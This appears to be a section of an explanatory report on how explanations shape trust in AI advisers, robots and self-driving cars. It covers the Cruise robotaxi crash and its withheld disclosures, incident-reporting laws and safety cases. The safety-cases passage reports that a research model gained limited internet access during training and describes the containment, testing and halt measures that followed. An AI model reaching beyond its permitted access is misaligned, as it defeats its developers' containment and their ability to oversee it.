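Two recent experiments, both involving simulated cooking, produced different effects on trust. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people tried to soft-boil eggs in a simulated machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An optimiser, a program that searches for good settings by trial and error, suggested starting values, some of which were wrong. Participants cooked three eggs given only these values, then three more given an explanation of which settings to change and within what range. They had five attempts at each egg and learned after each attempt whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked.

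Participants produced a perfect egg in 29% of tasks without explanations and 54% with them. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, a small but significant increase. The format of the explanation (a bar chart, a set of rules or a few sentences) made no significant difference.

Part of the improvement may be practice, since the eggs without explanations always came first. The explanations also gave away much of the answer. For an ostrich egg, the explanation named the three settings the optimiser had wrong and gave a narrow range for each that included the correct value. Participants had good reason to trust this advice more, because it was better. But nobody received a deliberately wrong explanation, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed one.

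Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A *contrastive* explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing instead of another. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it is enough to answer that it had its own card and preferred to use it, which are two of the six parts.

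Winikoff showed people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed 104 responses. On a five-point scale, people given contrastive explanations had a median trust of 3.5 in the robot and 3.67 in the drone, significantly higher than people given full explanations. But the medians for people given no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation led to significantly higher trust than that. In two of the six scenes, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

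Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. A list of six reasons also gives a reader more to disagree with. A contrastive explanation may compare the action with an alternative the reader didn't have in mind. One explained why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in that scene.

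Participants in the egg-cooking experiment could act on an explanation and see what happened, while Winikoff's only read about systems and rated them. This may be why explanations raised trust in one experiment but not the other. Winikoff did not measure reliance, and he excluded 27 people who answered his short and long trust questions inconsistently, so his results reflect people with fairly settled opinions.

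### Practising on the adviser's mistakes

If people trust a system wrongly because they don't know its weaknesses, letting them look for its mistakes might help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI system gave them advice that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most.

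Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise. They worked through eight more reviews, corrected the highlights and said whether the advice was right, and the software then told them what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. These are the averages for the people who did the exercise:

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
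|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Changed to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Participants became less willing to take the system's advice and no better at rejecting bad advice. They would have scored 80% by always agreeing with the system.

He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The exercise was unrepresentative, since the advice was wrong in four of its eight reviews. But participants had underestimated the system from the start: before the exercise they thought about six of its ten answers were right, and their estimates hardly changed afterwards. The change in reliance also did not differ significantly between the control group and the other groups, so some of the decline may be due to tiredness after a long session.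 The experiment gives good reason to doubt that debugging practice helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

Engineers who work mostly on failed runs see a biased sample and may come to think a system is worse than it is. But they can also trust an automatic diagnosis too readily.

### Telling users which answers to doubt

A user who knows that a system is right 80% of the time still doesn't know when it is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of hinting at which answers might be wrong. In the study, 272 people judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. All but one group had help from an AI system that was right in 80% of cases.

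| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. They also averaged more than the 80% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. People hope for this kind of gain when a human and a machine work together, but it doesn't always happen. Behzad and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) for the finding that too much trust can leave people doing worse than either they or the AI would alone.

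The hints could also mislead people. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI had low confidence in half of its wrong answers and high confidence in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw a hint (its confidence or its accuracy on similar people) were less likely to follow wrong answers when the hint was low and more likely to follow them when it was high. They relied on the hint rather than the answer, so their trust could be only as accurate as the hint.

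### Explaining only when trust is too low or too high

Srinivasan and Thomason gave people different information depending on how much they already trusted the AI advising them. Each participant worked through 30 science questions or, if they were a medical doctor, 30 diagnoses. For each problem, they answered, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

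The doctors' trust affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the main experiments, the AI either gave reasons for its answer only when the user's trust was below 5, or gave reasons it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. The table shows the changes compared with an AI that never gave reasons. It covers only the problems where the user's trust was low or high and her first answer differed from the AI's.

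| | Supporting reasons when trust was low | Reasons for doubt when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting right advice | Down 13–31% | – |
| Accepting wrong advice | – | Down 10–23% |
| Both mistakes together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Correct final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Showing reasons every time helped less and sometimes did harm. Doctors' final diagnoses were less accurate when they always saw supporting reasons than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose users to more misleading ones.

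The reasons didn't indicate whether an answer was right, because a language model had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. The benefit probably came from making people reconsider when they were most likely to be careless. A forced ten-second pause, with no new information, also reduced mistakes when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

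One could object that this method steers people by choosing which reasons they see. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to create trust, from "trust empowerment", which gives people everything relevant and lets them decide. Srinivasan and Thomason's method selects information, but to lower trust as well as to raise it. It could fairly be defended on the grounds that users made better decisions, but that defence holds only while the system's designer wants accurate trust rather than more trust.

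The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a trust rating after every problem, and their attempts to estimate trust from people's behaviour alone were not accurate enough. Participants learned the correct answer every time, whereas doctors often don't. The groups were also small, with 20 or 30 people each.

### What passengers were told, and when

A driver has less time than a doctor to take in an explanation, so its wording and timing matter more. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator in which the car sometimes braked by itself. A message that described only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred a message that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it. They drove most safely when they heard both, but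 this also increased their negative feelings, so the message they liked best was not the safest.

The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a simulator study in which 32 people met situations such as a swerving vehicle or an approaching police car. The automated car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations promoted trust only if they came before the action. The researchers had expected more information to reduce anxiety and mental workload, but it affected neither. With an early explanation, the driver can still compare it with the road and step in, but the researchers only asked participants about trust and did not test whether they stepped in at the right times.

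Other studies broadly agree. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review of 59 articles, found that giving reasons for the car's action works better than describing the action, and recommends giving them in advance. But passengers may not always need a reason. In *What and When to Explain?*, people rode in real vehicles with a mixed-reality display of what the car had perceived. The display improved their trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden, even when it did not explain why the car acted as it did.

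There is less evidence that explanations improve what drivers do in automated cars. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator study with 64 people in a car that drove itself but could ask them to take over. An explanatory display did not make them take over significantly faster.

### Good driving with a wrong explanation

All these explanations were meant to be correct, but Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested incorrect ones in *What Did My Car Say?*. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly and lawfully. Each participant watched nine scenes three times, in random order, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation gave the pedestrian as the reason, the second gave a cyclist, and the third gave a cyclist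 and added a claim that the car was merging right.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on it in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants became less confident in the car's driving although the driving had not changed. Explanations that described a wrong action lowered that confidence more if the action would have caused an accident, even though the car never took it. In those scenes, confidence in the driving was about 0.45 points lower.

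Whether this loss of trust is justified depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the explanation and the braking both use the same list of detected objects, a car that reports a cyclist has probably mistaken the pedestrian for one. The Uber test car repeatedly misclassified a woman pushing a bicycle, which shows how serious such an error can be. If a separate program writes the explanation after the decision, the mistake may not reflect a problem with the driving. A passenger can't tell which kind of car she is in, so it makes sense for her to be more cautious.

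The study may exaggerate the effect, because people who see the same scene three times will notice that the explanations conflict. Most participants were also young, many of them probably students, and they judged videos instead of riding in a car. Even with accurate explanations, only 37% would have relied on the car. The car handled the scenes they watched perfectly, so that share is too low, but a careful person might want more evidence than a few short clips.

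Kaufman and colleagues did not test the more dangerous case, a convincing explanation of bad driving. They cite earlier research on other systems, where non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. Their own participants noticed the errors because they could see the road.

### Can the user check the answer?

The most important condition for justified trust is probably that the explanation points to something the user can check with less effort than solving the problem herself. Such an explanation helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. A passenger who hears that the car is braking for a pedestrian can look for the pedestrian. But a traveller who sees which words made a hotel review look fake still doesn't know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

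The same difference applies to language-model agents. In the film-ranking run, the agent could have explained that it compared two top-ten lists and found five films in common. That explanation would have been faithful, but it would not have revealed the mistake. If the agent had shown the retrieved table next to its own list, the user could have seen within seconds that *Demon Slayer* was missing.

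People also need a reason to check a system's answers. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, and are more careful about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet. Several of the methods that improved reliance in their review make people think before they accept advice, or give them a second opinion. Explanations that show similar examples or highlight important features had no effect, and neither did showing the system's uncertainty. The uncertainty finding conflicts with Behzad and colleagues' result, and this conflict suggests that the task and the quality of the estimate matter.

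This evidence is a limited guide for designing a car or a medical tool. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. An expert may be able to check explanations that a novice can't, and a user with months of experience may already know where the system fails.

Checking also becomes harder to sustain as systems improve. If a car's display is wrong once in 10,000 trips, a passenger who compares it with the road every time will almost never find an error, so she has little reason to continue. The display can also show her only part of what she needs to know. In the example of the car whose sensors reach 60 metres, she could check that the obstacle had appeared on the screen, but not that the car had only half a second to spare.

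## What does explaining a failure do for the public and regulators?

Researchers study how a robot's response to its own mistake affects how far people trust it afterward. Typically, participants work with a robot that makes a scripted error and then offers an explanation, an apology, a promise, a denial or nothing. The researchers measure trust before and after. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers expect explanations to restore trust by informing people, but experiments on all these responses have had mixed results.

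### What a robot can say after a mistake

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that has gone to the wrong room either says that it mixed up the room numbers or explains that a smudge on its cameras confused it, that a staff member has cleaned the lens, and that the mistake won't happen again. The longer explanation combines a cause, a repair and a promise, so if it restored more trust, naming the cause might not be the reason.

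*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements, and that adding an apology helps further. However, a robot that promises to improve and then fails again loses more trust than one that gave no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial can also be worse for trust than saying nothing.

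These repairs weaken as failures accumulate. Esterwood and Robert found that after three failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). There is less evidence about how long a successful repair lasts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust after a scripted failure, after an apology and again after a short period of reflection. The apology only partly restored people's belief in the robot's reliability. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. The reflection period was too short to show much about trust over the following weeks.

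*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which trust recovered most when the explanation attributed the failure to something outside the robot. A company therefore has a reason to point to outside causes even when its product was also at fault. Researchers script both the failure and the explanation in such experiments, so the results show which explanations restore trust but not whether that trust is justified.

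### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a road against the signal and stopped in the lane next to an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the driver fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

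In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released a review of its conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. It explained the dragging as follows:

1. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
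2. The software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car instead of the front.
3. For a side collision, the software chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map kept the software from recognising this.

Exponent names the second step as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Both seem to be but-for causes, since the car would probably have stayed where it was if either had been right. The software had also stopped consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect the pullover, because the software responds the same way to a collision with any non-vehicle. The software never detected that someone was under the car, and the car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body.

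Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, looks for the cause in an earlier design choice. Cruise had built a car that could hit something it presumed might be a person and drive off again by itself a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Better collision detection would have prevented this dragging, but requiring the car to wait for a person to check would also cover collisions that the software misclassifies in other ways.

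The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent attributes it to the Nissan and thinks the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But by Exponent's calculation, the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, so the robotaxi had about 2.1 seconds to react. It sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before the impact. Koopman adds that it had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Outsiders can't fully check Exponent's reasoning, because large parts of the public version of its report are blacked out.

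### What Cruise disclosed

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting this, and what they said about the Nissan was true. But more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. At those briefings, employees tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman.

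Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of events after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

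The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, but not its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman argues that poor disclosure was the main reason Cruise had to shut down. Poor disclosure clearly made things worse, but full disclosure would not have removed the safety ground. To resume service, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension.

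Cruise recalled 950 cars and prepared a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. But NHTSA had opened its investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, a question the update did not address.

In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accepted a settlement with Cruise (CPUC, *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024*, 2024). Cruise paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) calls the maximum penalty. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024).

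Cruise had talked about rebuilding public trust. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, objected that being trusted is different from being trustworthy, and that the right question was what Cruise had to do to earn trust.

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both treated Cruise's wider safety processes as outside their scope. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, went further in its 2019 report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's limited oversight of testing, and a better pedestrian detector would not have fixed any of these problems.

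### What the law asks for after an incident

NHTSA's crash reports cover what happened, and newer AI laws also require more information about the event than about its cause. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It excludes most cars, which fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced AI models.

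| Law | Usual deadline | Does it ask for a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Not in the report, but the company must then investigate |
| SB 53 | 15 days | No, only a report |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, only a report |

Under Article 73, a company must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on to December 2027 at the earliest.

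SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports to include the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding because it explicitly calls for a root-cause analysis.

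Short reporting deadlines make sense for a warning but don't leave enough time for a reliable explanation. Exponent dated its analysis ten weeks after the Cruise collision. A law meant to establish causes therefore needs to require a second, later report, preferably checked by someone outside the company.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that safety cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but says it is still working towards full safety cases.

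OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes changes that followed a failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

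The incident would show that a safety case needs to support the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet, and the containment tests would provide evidence for that claim. Removing the connection works whatever led the model to use it. To claim that retraining had removed the behaviour, the developer would need a much better explanation of why the model acted as it did. Either way, the developer is arguing that its own product is safe, so regulators need enough of the underlying evidence to be able to challenge its argument.

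### Should test results count for more than explanations?

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel argue that regulators should rely more on validation, partly because explanations can mislead. They describe a "halo effect", in which a misleading explanation leads people to accept advice without checking it. Making a complex model explainable can also reduce its accuracy or delay its release, whereas a regulator can test a system's results without understanding how it works. They recommend testing before and after release, independent auditors, and liability rules that make developers pay for harm.

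The Cruise case supports part of this argument. Cruise gave regulators an explanation that was accurate about the Nissan but left out the dragging. An independent test of how the car behaved after a collision would have been harder to present selectively.

But test results alone may not show whether a repair has removed the cause of a failure. The October collision was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. A single event is a weak basis for an estimate, but suppose the true rate was one injury per five million miles. An unrepaired fleet would then have about a 37% chance of driving the next five million miles without another injury. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, a regulator would need about 15 million miles without an injury. Waiting for such evidence on public roads is a poor plan, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

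Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel acknowledge an "accountability gap" in reliable but opaque systems, because outsiders can't tell whether an error came from the data, the algorithm or something external. They also write that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should invest in explanations where the costs are reasonable.

An explanation can also make testing more efficient. From Exponent's account, a tester knows to place a dummy low against the front bumper with only one limb visible to the lidar, and to repeat the test with correct and incorrect lane labels on the map. If the repaired car stays still every time, the regulator has better evidence about this cause than millions of ordinary miles could provide, but still needs those miles to look for undiscovered causes.
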